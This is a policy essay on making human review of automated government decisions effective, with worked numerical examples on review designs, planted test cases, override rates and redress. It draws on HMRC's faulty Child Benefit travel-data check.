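Reviewers also catch some errors much more easily than others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had to identify the legal provision that a piece of online content violated, with help from an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong one. Their odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high when the AI's suggestion was out of scope as when it was a near miss. A change of that size would raise a success rate of 33% to about 84%. Changing the format of the advice also raised accuracy by 28 percentage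 points when the AI was wrong.

The wrong section number in the housing amendment was a near miss of this kind, because the act it cited was real. As models improve, they make fewer absurd mistakes, so near misses may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to find, but each would be harder to spot.

Working conditions probably explain some of the variation too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that people rely too much on automated advice when the task is complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. A caseworker with ten minutes for each file, a complicated set of rules and no feedback on past decisions is therefore at particular risk of relying too much on the tool.

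### From experiments to real agencies

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight is mostly controlled studies or theory, and that researchers are only starting to study how people oversee AI at work. The professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in an online game, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not open a policy manual, as they could on the job if they had time.

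The Colorado trial shows how much the setting can change the result. In 90 comparisons, the quality team also judged the model's unedited drafts against the questions the agency had actually sent in the same cases. They preferred the drafts in 54% and the agency's questions in 31%, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. All eight officials called the tool useful, and an agency with only this evidence would probably have bought it.

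But the officials who worked without the model also did better than the agency had done originally. The quality team preferred their drafts in 56% of comparisons and the original questions in 26%. Using the model saved officials an average of four seconds per case, which was not statistically significant. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the unaided officials did so well: they may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they were in a trial.

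This is a problem for Green's proposal, because if officials review more carefully during a test than in their everyday work, an agency could show in good faith that its oversight works and later find that it doesn't. His requirement that agencies keep monitoring after approval is therefore as important as the test. The trial also suggests that agencies may be able to get some of the improvement they hope for from AI by giving officials more time and presenting cases more clearly.

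Reviewers at work also face pressures that experiments usually leave out. In the Netherlands, a public register of algorithms describes Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, and stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they disagree with Avola they may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check, so agreeing takes less work. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, disagreeing with the AI took no more effort than agreeing, which may be one reason participants disagreed so often.

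People may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, alongside a randomised trial. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40% in the evaluation, but caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

Better models would change some of these findings more than others. The Colorado researchers used a small open model because claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems, and a current model might well draft better questions. Gosciak and colleagues set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so their results are more about people than about any particular model. A more accurate chatbot would mislead caseworkers less often, but nothing in the experiment suggests they would get better at recognising its remaining mistakes.

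There is less evidence on making rules than on applying them. None of these experiments asked government lawyers to find mistakes in an AI-drafted bill or economists to check an impact assessment. The test with legal provisions comes closest, and it supports the worry about near misses. Still, a ministry can't assume that its lawyers will perform like the caseworkers, because lawyers usually know the subject better and have more time for each clause, but they also have to find omissions, which researchers know less about.

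An agency also can't judge how well its reviewers perform by how often they override the tool. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and caseworkers override 50. If they override the 50 wrong ones, every final decision is right. If they override 50 correct ones instead, 100 final decisions are wrong, twice as many as without review. The override rate is 5% in both cases, so the agency has to check independently which decisions were right.

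## What makes a human review more than a signature?

A caseworker can sign off a flagged claim without learning anything about it, and the file will look the same as if they had examined it carefully. Whether a claim gets a careful examination depends partly on the caseworker, but mostly on conditions the agency controls.

### Six conditions for effective review

The conditions below come from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), part of its TechDispatch series on new technology. The EDPS builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz and colleagues name four requirements: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to prevent harm. The EDPS adds practical needs such as time and training. For the benefits agency, the conditions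 and the signs that one is missing might look like this:

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to release a payment against the tool's advice, without fear of punishment | Notes express doubt, but the decision follows the tool |
| Time | Long enough to read the documents and telephone the claimant | Most reviews end before anyone could have read the bank statement |
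| Expertise | Knowledge of the benefit rules and of the tool's typical mistakes | Caseworkers can't decide a claim when the tool is down |
| Suitable intentions | A wish to get the claim right | Targets count closed files and ignore mistakes |
| Usable explanation | The specific fact behind the flag | Caseworkers justify decisions by repeating the tool's wording |
| Clear interface | The evidence on screen, and two answers that are equally easy to give | Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form |

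An agency can formally authorise staff to override a tool but stop them from doing so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, reports that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct it, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

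The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends stating the power to override in the job description. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system without reprisal. A caseworker who finds ten claims in a row where the software has read monthly wages as weekly ones could then stop the software from flagging more claims, instead of only correcting those ten.

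Employers often shape whether reviewers have "suitable intentions". Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices and could stop them. But management's targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, so many staff sent them on without a proper check, and replacing those staff would have changed little unless the targets also changed.

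Explanations are the hardest condition to get right, because a bad one can do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five other experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation such as "£9,000 received on 3 May, not declared" passes that test, because the caseworker can open the statement and ask about one payment. To check "unusual income pattern", the caseworker would have to reconstruct the claimant's income.

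The interface should also avoid suggesting the answer. The Dutch authority gives the example of a risk score shown in red, which can imply fraud before anyone has read the file. Staff save time by agreeing if only disagreement requires a written reason, as in the US housing department's spreadsheet of rules to repeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends asking for reasons whether staff agree or disagree.

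Good conditions don't make every tool acceptable. According to the EDPS's checklist, a public body should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The imagined agency's tool seems to fail this test badly, since caseworkers ought to reject more than five in six of its flags. But the harm comes from holding the payment, so the agency could prevent it by paying flagged claimants while it checks their files. A wrong flag would then take up ten minutes of staff time, and no family would wait. The agency would have to recover some wrong payments, so it might still hold the largest ones.

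### What can a caseworker check in one minute?

In the earlier example of a million claims, the tool flags 58,500. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 9,750 hours a year, or about six full-time caseworkers if each spends 1,600 hours a year on files. At one minute each, it takes 975 hours, which one caseworker could work in about seven months.

In one minute, a caseworker can check that the flag belongs to the right person and that the income field has no misplaced decimal point. An experienced caseworker might also notice that the address is blank because the claimant lives at a protected address. These errors are worth catching, but a minute isn't long enough to read three months of bank statements or phone the woman whose £9,000 came from an insurer, let alone wait for her to send the insurer's letter.

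Suppose caseworkers release 90% of the correct claims in the flagged pile when they have ten minutes per claim, but only half when they have one minute. The shorter review would save 8,775 hours of staff time, or about 27 minutes for each of the additional 19,800 families it would leave without their money.

Ten minutes is also only an average. If one file in ten needs an hour, the agency needs another 4,875 hours, which it will not have if it planned for ten minutes a file. Caseworkers would then have to rush either the difficult files or all the others. The EDPS's checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, whereas a daily target sets a minimum. The checklist also recommends no other duties during oversight.

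Some reviews need much less time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two radiologists together took an average of 21 seconds to decide whether a set of breast X-rays needed follow-up, and 13 seconds with AI support. With the AI, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%, but the share of cancers they found fell by 7%. An agency that introduces a tool to save time should measure both false alarms and missed cases before it shortens the review.

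### Five ways to arrange the review

The agency also has to decide who looks at which cases, and when they see the tool's answer. Each arrangement deals with a different error:

| Design | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the output first | Gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge | Reviewers accept wrong outputs |
| Reviewer decides first | Copying a wrong output | A full decision on every case, and less use of good advice |
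| Two reviewers | One reviewer's slips, prejudice or unusual strictness | Twice the staff time, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Cases the tool missed | Many hours for each error found |
| Referral of uncertain cases only | Mistakes in borderline cases | Nobody sees the tool's confident mistakes |

People are faster and more confident when they see the output first, according to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), but they follow wrong advice less if they must commit to an answer before seeing it. However, experts who decide first also make less use of advice that is more accurate than their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found both effects in radiology, where participants who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague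 when they disagreed with it, so the design weakened another safeguard.

The added time is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase, while *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which combines studies of lung scans, estimates an extra 77.5 seconds a case, though the difference was not statistically significant. The same delay on 58,500 claims would add about 1,260 hours. Deciding first also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

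If the benefits agency sends caseworkers only flagged claims, they know the tool's answer before they open the file, even if the screen hides the score. They can reach their own decision before knowing that answer only if the agency mixes in unflagged claims. The Dutch authority suggests adding random cases for this reason. Adding one unflagged claim for every ten flagged ones would take 975 hours a year. It would catch only about six missed irregular claims, so the main benefit would be that caseworkers could no longer be certain that the tool had flagged a file in their queue.

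When two reviewers work in sequence, the second sees the first one's decision and may copy it, just as people copy a machine. They can avoid this by working in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. Suppose two caseworkers, each right 90% of the time, separately decide all 58,500 flagged claims, and a third, equally accurate, settles their disagreements. If their errors are independent, the third has to settle 10,530 cases, and the number of wrong decisions falls from 5,850 to 1,638. That takes 11,505 more hours, or about 2.7 hours for each mistake avoided, so the agency may want to reserve parallel review for large sums. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and includes collective decisions among its safeguards.

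Using two reviewers also helps a ministry with a single draft bill estimate how many mistakes remain unfound. Suppose one lawyer finds eight mistakes in the housing bill and a second, working separately, finds six, of which four are the same. The second lawyer found half of the first one's mistakes, so a reasonable guess is that six is about half of the total. That puts the total at about 12, of which the lawyers have found ten. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The guess will be too low if some mistakes, such as a missing statute, are hard for both lawyers to find, but it still gives the ministry a reason not to treat the list of ten as complete.

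Random checks of unflagged cases help estimate how many irregular claims the tool misses, but they catch few of them. The EDPS's checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. If the agency spent ten minutes on each of a tenth of its unflagged claims, the work would take about 15,700 hours, more than reviewing all the flagged ones. About 900 of the 1,000 irregular claims would still go undiscovered. The EDPS notes that such checks usually come after the decision has taken effect, and it recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

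Referring only uncertain cases takes the least work. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If a person who is right 85% of the time decides those 200, they will make 30 mistakes. The machine's other 40 mistakes remain, so the total falls from 100 to 70 for a fifth of the work of a full review. This only works if the machine's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and the EDPS warns that this is often not the case. For example, a machine might refer a claim with two conflicting income records but not a claim with a single wrong record, because nothing in the second claim looks uncertain.

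### Quintarelli's prediction poisoning

In *Reinforcing human centrality in AI through Prediction Poisoning* (2019), the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli proposed a more unusual way to put redress by design into practice. He starts with a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic machine. If the doctor overrules the machine and is wrong, people will ask why he ignored a correct warning. If he goes along with it and both are wrong, he can reply that the machine gave the same diagnosis. Agreeing is easier to defend, so he has a reason to agree even when he believes the machine is mistaken.

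Quintarelli would remove that reason by secretly reversing some of the machine's answers. The system keeps a record of which ones. The doctor knows that this happens but not in which cases, so "the machine said so" is no longer a defence, because the machine may have said the opposite. The doctor's safest course is to report what he really thinks. The system then compares his answer with the machine's real one, which produces four possible outcomes:

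| Answer on the screen | Doctor's response | Doctor and machine really | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Agrees | Agree | The diagnosis stands |
| Real | Disagrees | Disagree | Third opinion |
| Reversed | Disagrees | Agree | The doctor's diagnosis stands |
| Reversed | Agrees | Disagree | Third opinion |

Suppose the machine detects a disease, but its answer is reversed so that the screen shows "no disease". If the doctor diagnoses the disease anyway, the diagnosis matches the machine's original finding and the case needs no further review. A doctor who accepts "no disease" has reached a different conclusion from the machine, so the case goes for a third opinion, either to another doctor or to a second machine with a different algorithm and different training, whose answers are not reversed.

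The benefit depends on how often the doctor and the machine make the same mistakes. Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the machine is right in 900 and the reviewer in 850. If their errors are independent, the cases divide as follows:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

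The reviewer and the machine disagree in 220 cases (135 + 85), which go to a third opinion. In 15 cases they make the same mistake and nobody notices. If the reviewer always agreed with the machine, all 100 of the machine's mistakes would pass.

The third opinion will sometimes be wrong too. If it is right in 90% of the 220 cases, it leaves 22 mistakes, bringing the total to 37. It has to be right in more than 61% of the 220 cases to be worth having, because always siding with the machine would settle 135 of them correctly.

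Real errors are rarely independent. The reviewer and the machine usually read the same file, so both may mistake a large unexplained payment for undeclared income. If they share *s* errors, the number of disagreements is 100 + 150 − 2*s*, because each shared error removes one disagreement from the machine's mistakes and one from the reviewer's.

| Shared errors that pass | Disagreements referred | Machine errors that a third opinion could correct |
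|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent) | 220 | 85 |
| 60 | 130 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, the reviewer makes every mistake the machine makes and 50 more. The agency pays for 1,000 reviews and 50 third opinions and does no better than the machine alone. A manager who saw referrals fall from 220 to 50 might think the system was improving. Reversing answers can stop a reviewer from copying the machine, but the same document can still mislead both, so the reviewer also needs new facts.

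### Deception, cost and harm

Quintarelli's reviewers agree in general to work with false answers, which makes the deception milder than a secret test. But a caseworker may still unknowingly pass a false answer on to a claimant, for example by telling her that the system has flagged her claim when it hasn't.

The false answers also make the advice worse. If the system reverses one answer in ten at random, a machine that is right 90% of the time will show the reviewer answers that are right only 82% of the time. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time would do better to ignore them. The agency could instead hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has decided. Comparing the two answers afterwards would produce the same 220 referrals without deceiving the reviewer.

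Hiding the answer is better in most cases. Prediction poisoning has an advantage when managers want to measure copying, because a reviewer who judges independently would accept about 22 of every 100 reversed answers, while one who always agrees would accept all 100. But it works only for answers that have an opposite. A program can change "eligible" to "not eligible", but a draft clause on tenancy deposits has no obvious opposite.

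This takes a lot of work, since one person decides every case and another decides 220 of them again. Quintarelli replies that doctors could work faster if they knew that an AI was checking their answers. They might, but hurried doctors may also make more mistakes, and the radiologists who saved eight seconds with AI found fewer cancers. He also suggests that in some countries the doctor and patient could discuss the machine's confidence and the cost before paying for a third opinion. A benefits agency shouldn't copy that idea, because it would make claimants pay to correct the agency's mistakes.

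A reversed answer could directly hurt a patient if a doctor believed a false "no disease" and sent them home. Quintarelli's design is supposed to prevent this by detecting the disagreement and calling for a third opinion. This protection works only if the record is intact and the opinion arrives in time. A software failure could leave the false answer in place, and a patient with an acute illness may not be able to wait. The hospital would have caused such a mistake on purpose, whereas with an ordinary tool it would be an accident.

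### Planting test cases

A milder method is to give reviewers test cases with known answers. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn at once whether they have found a planted threat. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

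Reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of a tool's mistakes as the tool improves, because people are worse at finding targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes lower detection rates when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do, because people examine fewer objects and become less willing to report a target. Planted threats help because they make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Caseworkers who review flagged claims see wrong flags all day, but a lawyer who checks an accurate drafting tool may go weeks without seeing a mistake.

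The Dutch authority calls the equivalent for automated decisions "mystery shopping": the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists it as an option. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they don't harm anyone or make operators perform worse. An invented claimant meets the first condition, because no family is waiting for the money. For a drafting tool, the ministry should plant mistakes in a practice copy of an old bill, never in the bill it is about to send to parliament.

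Suppose the agency plants 200 invented claims over a year, 100 with a wrong output and 100 with a right one. The right outputs are needed because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If caseworkers override 70 of the wrong outputs and 10 of the right ones, their error detection rate is 70% and their wrongful override rate is 10%. The test takes about 33 hours of their time. With 100 wrong outputs, the true detection rate could be between about 60% and 78%. That is precise enough to show whether review works at all, but not to rank 20 caseworkers.

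The test cases have to resemble real mistakes. If the agency plants a claimant born in 1875, it will learn only that its staff can spot absurd errors, when plausible ones are harder to catch. The agency also needs somebody to play the invented claimant when caseworkers telephone. Otherwise the test measures how well caseworkers read a file but not how well they find new information, which is their best means of correcting the tool.

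### Why an override rate is not enough

The override rate is often the first figure an agency has because it is easy to collect. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether that reflects good review depends on how often the system is right. Officers who made no mistakes would follow 95% of its recommendations if 95% were right, but if only 80% were right, the officers accepted at least 15 wrong ones in every 100 cases.

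An override rate can therefore show that review is failing if the agency has an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. In the imagined agency, 49,500 of the 58,500 flags are wrong. If caseworkers overrode only 5% of the flags, they would release at most 2,925 claims, and at least 46,575 families with correct claims would still be waiting.

An override rate that looks right doesn't prove that review works, because caseworkers may be overriding the wrong outputs, as in the earlier example of 50 overrides. The EDPS's checklist therefore lists the error detection rate beside override frequency as a measure of oversight. If reviewers record an answer before they see the tool's, the agency can also use a measure from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the share of correct final answers in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. In the 220 disagreements above, a reviewer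 who always switched to the tool's answer would score 61%, and one who never did would score 39%. A reviewer who scores 75% has some ability to tell when to switch.

For real cases, someone has to establish the right answer, and it matters which cases they check. The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, but such a log omits the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends also auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the tool. The sample should include both favourable and unfavourable decisions, because reviewers may take more care over one kind. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh a successful candidate's answers but may reject another candidate with a click because of a low score.

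*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers detect and correct errors. An agency can truthfully record on a checklist that a system has a stop button, even if staff are afraid to press it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns of "compliance washing" and argues that organisations should assess their reviewers' competence and performance, not only record that a reviewer exists.

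Measuring reviewers this way can discourage them from overriding the system. The Polish advisers knew that the system recorded every correction, and they seldom made one. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, depending largely on how managers conduct and explain it. The agency could start by publishing results for whole teams and using them to look for reasons why reviewers miss errors. If caseworkers detect 80% of planted errors in the morning and 55% in the last hour of a shift, the agency should reduce the number of files per shift before retraining anyone.

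## How is redress built into a system from the start?

Even careful reviewers miss some of a tool's mistakes, so the people affected need a way to get those mistakes corrected. A benefits agency has to set this up before the first complaint arrives.

### Eight thousand payments stopped by mistake

In August 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, began a large check of Child Benefit claims against travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find parents who had moved abroad. In a pilot the year before, staff first checked payroll records to see whether the parent still earned wages in the UK. For the rollout, HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned to use. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff and moved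 it to the end of the process.

More than 8,000 eligible claimants then lost their payments without warning. One problem was that the records showed only the departure of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland. The records also included airline bookings that nobody had used, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) calculates that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated to be ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot.

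HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 with three changes that did not require better matching software. It put the payroll check back at the start, gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments, and let them send evidence online.

Suppose the imagined benefits agency runs a similar check. A hospital cleaner in Belfast receives £45 a week for her two children. On 3 July she flies to Spain for a week's holiday, then flies to Dublin and takes the bus home. The agency's tool finds a record of her departure but none of her return, so it flags her claim, as its designers intended. An official approves the flag and the payments stop.

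Correcting a wrong decision takes nine steps, and each depends on something the agency has to prepare before the tool makes its first decision. The last column shows where each step fits in ALTAI's definition of redress by design, under which organisations should detect, audit and rectify wrong decisions and, if possible, improve the system.

| Step | What the agency must prepare | Aim in ALTAI |
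|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that mentions the tool, and up-to-date contact details | Detect |
| Reasons | Software that passes on the fact behind each flag | Detect |
| Record | A log of the data, the version of the rule or model, and the official's action | Audit |
| Objection | A simple way to reply online, by telephone and on paper | Detect |
| Continued payment | A payment system that can keep paying while a case is open | None |
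| Fresh decision | A trained official who did not make the first decision and can change it | Rectify |
| Correction of records | A list of every system that received the result | Rectify |
| Repayment and compensation | Rules and a budget for arrears and other losses | Rectify, but only in part |
| Report to the owner | A named owner and a set of codes for causes | Improve |

Continued payment doesn't fit any of ALTAI's four aims, though it may matter most to the cleaner.

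### Notice and reasons

Without a notice, the cleaner finds out that her payments have stopped when her bank card doesn't work. If the notice doesn't mention an automated tool, she may suspect that a neighbour reported her or that she filled in a form wrongly, and she won't think to ask about travel records.

Yulu Pi and Maddie Proctor divide the search for redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence and responding to the outcome. Many people never start because they don't know that software was involved. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for about 20 months before the public learned of it. Later obstacles include a confusing choice of complaints bodies, software that outsiders can't inspect, and so many organisations behind one system that none is clearly responsible. An agency can remove much of this burden by naming one office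 for complaints in its decision letter and supplying the evidence itself.

The letter also has to give reasons. The law professors Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, call detailed reasons a precondition for any kind of human review, because nobody can check a decision without knowing what it rests on. They want the agency to disclose that it used a tool, which databases the tool drew on, what information about this person it considered and how the output affected the decision. In the cleaner's case, the letter could read:

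> We used a computer program to compare your claim with Home Office travel records. The records show that you left Belfast on 3 July and do not show a return. An official concluded that you no longer live in the UK. If you came back by another route, please send us one document that shows this, such as a recent payslip.

She can answer that in five minutes, but she would have much more trouble with a general account of how the matching works. Galetta and Hofmann point to France, where the law has allowed people since 2016 to ask which criteria an algorithm uses and how much weight each has. They consider the early results unpromising, because knowing how a system works often doesn't explain what happened in a particular case.

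The reasons also have to be the real ones. Galetta and Hofmann warn that when software reconstructs a plausible reason from a finished decision, that reason may differ from what influenced the result. If the letter gave "inconsistent address details" as the reason, the cleaner would send her tenancy agreement and leave the missing flight unexplained.

### A record of what happened

For each decision, the agency needs a log that a second official can follow. The cleaner's might contain:

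| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Home Office record retrieved on 1 September: departure 3 July, no return |
| Rule | Version 2.1: flag any claimant with no return after eight weeks |
| Output | Flag |
| Official's action | Approved after 40 seconds, no other records opened |
| Result sent to | Payment system, city housing office |

Suppose the agency adds a payroll check to the tool in October and the cleaner objects in November. Without the version number, a reviewer might run the current tool, get no flag and be unable to explain why her payments stopped. Without the official's entry, the reviewer might assume somebody had already looked at her payslips.

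Galetta and Hofmann want logs that reveal any later tampering, with data tagged so that officials can trace it through several systems. But a log of travel and wages is itself sensitive, so the agency should limit who can open it and delete it once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

Good records also let an agency count its mistakes and identify which decisions were wrong, which it must know before it can write to the right people. The Detail reported that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families, about twice the later figure. In March 2026 HMRC corrected its earlier data after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

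### Objecting while the money still arrives

The cleaner should be able to reply online, by telephone or on paper, with one case number for all three. She should also be able to ask a relative or an advice charity to reply for her.

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed ethical principles for AI. One principle was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. The submissions came mostly from companies and academics, and many asked for a process that was clear, affordable and easy to reach. None explained what that process would look like, or even whether people would use a website or write a letter.

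A poor appeals process discourages people from objecting. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, or expected no reply. If an agency receives few objections, its tool may therefore be accurate, or its appeals process may be putting people off.

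The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying while it waits for a reply. Suppose 1,000 flagged families each receive £180 every four weeks, and 38% of them have really left the country. If the agency pays everyone for four more weeks, it pays £68,400 to families who aren't entitled to it. If it stops paying at once, it withholds £111,600 from families who are.

Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, and suppose a pound withheld from an eligible family does *k* times as much harm as a pound paid to an ineligible one. Stopping payments at once does less harm than continuing them only if *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two harms are equal, more than half of the flags must be right. If withholding money is three times as bad, more than three quarters must be. HMRC's pilot, at 54%, would narrowly pass the first test but fail the second, and the rollout, at 38%, would fail both.

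The calculation somewhat understates the case for continuing payment, because the agency can recover part of what it overpays. But recovery leaves claimants in debt, so the letter should warn them that they may have to repay the extra weeks if they did move. If the agency withholds large sums, or payments where it suspects organised fraud, it should promise a decision within a few days.

It would be better still to hear the cleaner before deciding. Lyons and colleagues describe this as best practice in Australian administrative law, where officials warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. Galetta and Hofmann point out that software can draft a decision quickly, which leaves time to send the draft to the person for comment. An agency loses this advantage if it uses the time saved only to stop payments sooner.

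### A fresh decision

*Designing for Contestation*, by Lyons and colleagues, turns the main features of Australian administrative law into questions for designers. One is whether a review by an algorithm would simply produce the same decision. In the cleaner's case, a review by either an algorithm or an official would do so if it considered only the same travel records and not the payslip she sends.

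Australian law also distinguishes between two kinds of review. A merits review reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace the decision. A judicial review checks only whether the decision-making process was lawful, and can send the case back to the original decision-maker. The cleaner needs a merits review. A complaints office that could check only the procedure might find nothing wrong, because the tool matched the records, an official approved the flag and the letter went out on time.

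The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends examining a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence to judge how far they really take part in a decision. For the cleaner's appeal, this means the reviewer should be an official who did not approve the original flag, has time to open the payroll and school records, and can restart the payment the same day. The reviewer could look at her evidence first and form a view on where she lives, then read the log to see why the first official approved the flag.

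Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest a decision amounts to more than human intervention or general opposition to the result. A reviewer who writes "we have looked at your case again and our decision stands" has intervened but hasn't answered the woman who contested the decision. If the agency rejects her payslip, it should explain why (perhaps the employer also has an office in Spain) and tell her where she can appeal next.

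### Repairing the records and the loss

The reviewer accepts that the cleaner lives in Belfast and restarts her payments. But the agency has already told the city housing office that she moved abroad, and the housing office has cut her rent support. Because the log lists everyone who received the result, the agency can send them a correction under the same case number and ask the housing office to confirm that it has acted on it. Without the list, she would have to discover each consequence herself and prove to each office that she lives in Belfast.

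The travel database is harder to correct. Its record of her departure is true, and the Home Office may have no way to add a bus journey from Dublin. The next time the tool runs, it will find a departure without a return and flag her again. The agency needs its own note, such as "returned 10 July, evidence seen", which the tool checks before it produces a flag. The note should apply only to that trip, so that the tool can still flag her claim if she later emigrates.

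Then the agency has to pay what it owes. If it stopped paying her for six weeks, the arrears are £270, and she shouldn't have to apply for them. She may also have paid a £25 bank charge and a late fee on her rent. Dunton reports that by the end of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63. Those 51 are fewer than one in 150 of the eligible people who lost their payments. Many of the rest may have had no other costs, but others may not have known they could ask for compensation.

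A small automatic payment would reach everyone. Paying 8,000 people £50 each would cost £400,000, less than 1% of the £60 million that the first rollout saved. But £50 would be too little for a family that had lost its home, so the agency would still need to accept individual claims.

Some harms need more than money to repair. Pi and Proctor also count rehabilitation, apologies and guarantees that the harm won't happen again as forms of redress. They found that organisations rarely offer support for psychological distress, and that the complaint process can add to it. An agency can at least avoid making people explain the same events to several offices.

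### Telling the tool's owner

When the case closes, the reviewer records why the decision was wrong. The reason should be specific enough for the tool's owner to know what to change, such as "return through Dublin missing from travel data" rather than "decision changed". Bondy and Le Sueur (2012), who studied how to design redress against public bodies in England, observe that redress also lets those bodies monitor the quality of their original decisions.

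Redress requires someone to be responsible for the system. HMRC's internal auditors found that it had not put one senior person in charge of the Child Benefit programme, and that nobody was clearly accountable for approving major changes. Even if HMRC had received a hundred reports about Dublin in the first week, it might have had nobody whose job was to stop the letters. It also did not formally assess the risks before it moved the payroll check.

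Some reports should go to the people who write the rules. Suppose the law ends child benefit after eight weeks abroad, and a father loses it because he spent nine weeks with his daughter in a Madrid hospital. The data are right and the tool applied the law correctly. The reviewer may have no power to help him, but the agency can send the case to the ministry, which can propose an exception.

The owner should be careful about retraining a model on successful appeals, because they leave out people who were wrongly flagged but didn't object. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 100 people born in the country and 100 recent immigrants, and 60 of the first group appeal but only 20 of the second. A model trained on those appeals would wrongly learn that its flags for immigrants were usually right. Random checks of flagged and unflagged cases give a fairer measure of its mistakes.

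### A second way to reach a decision

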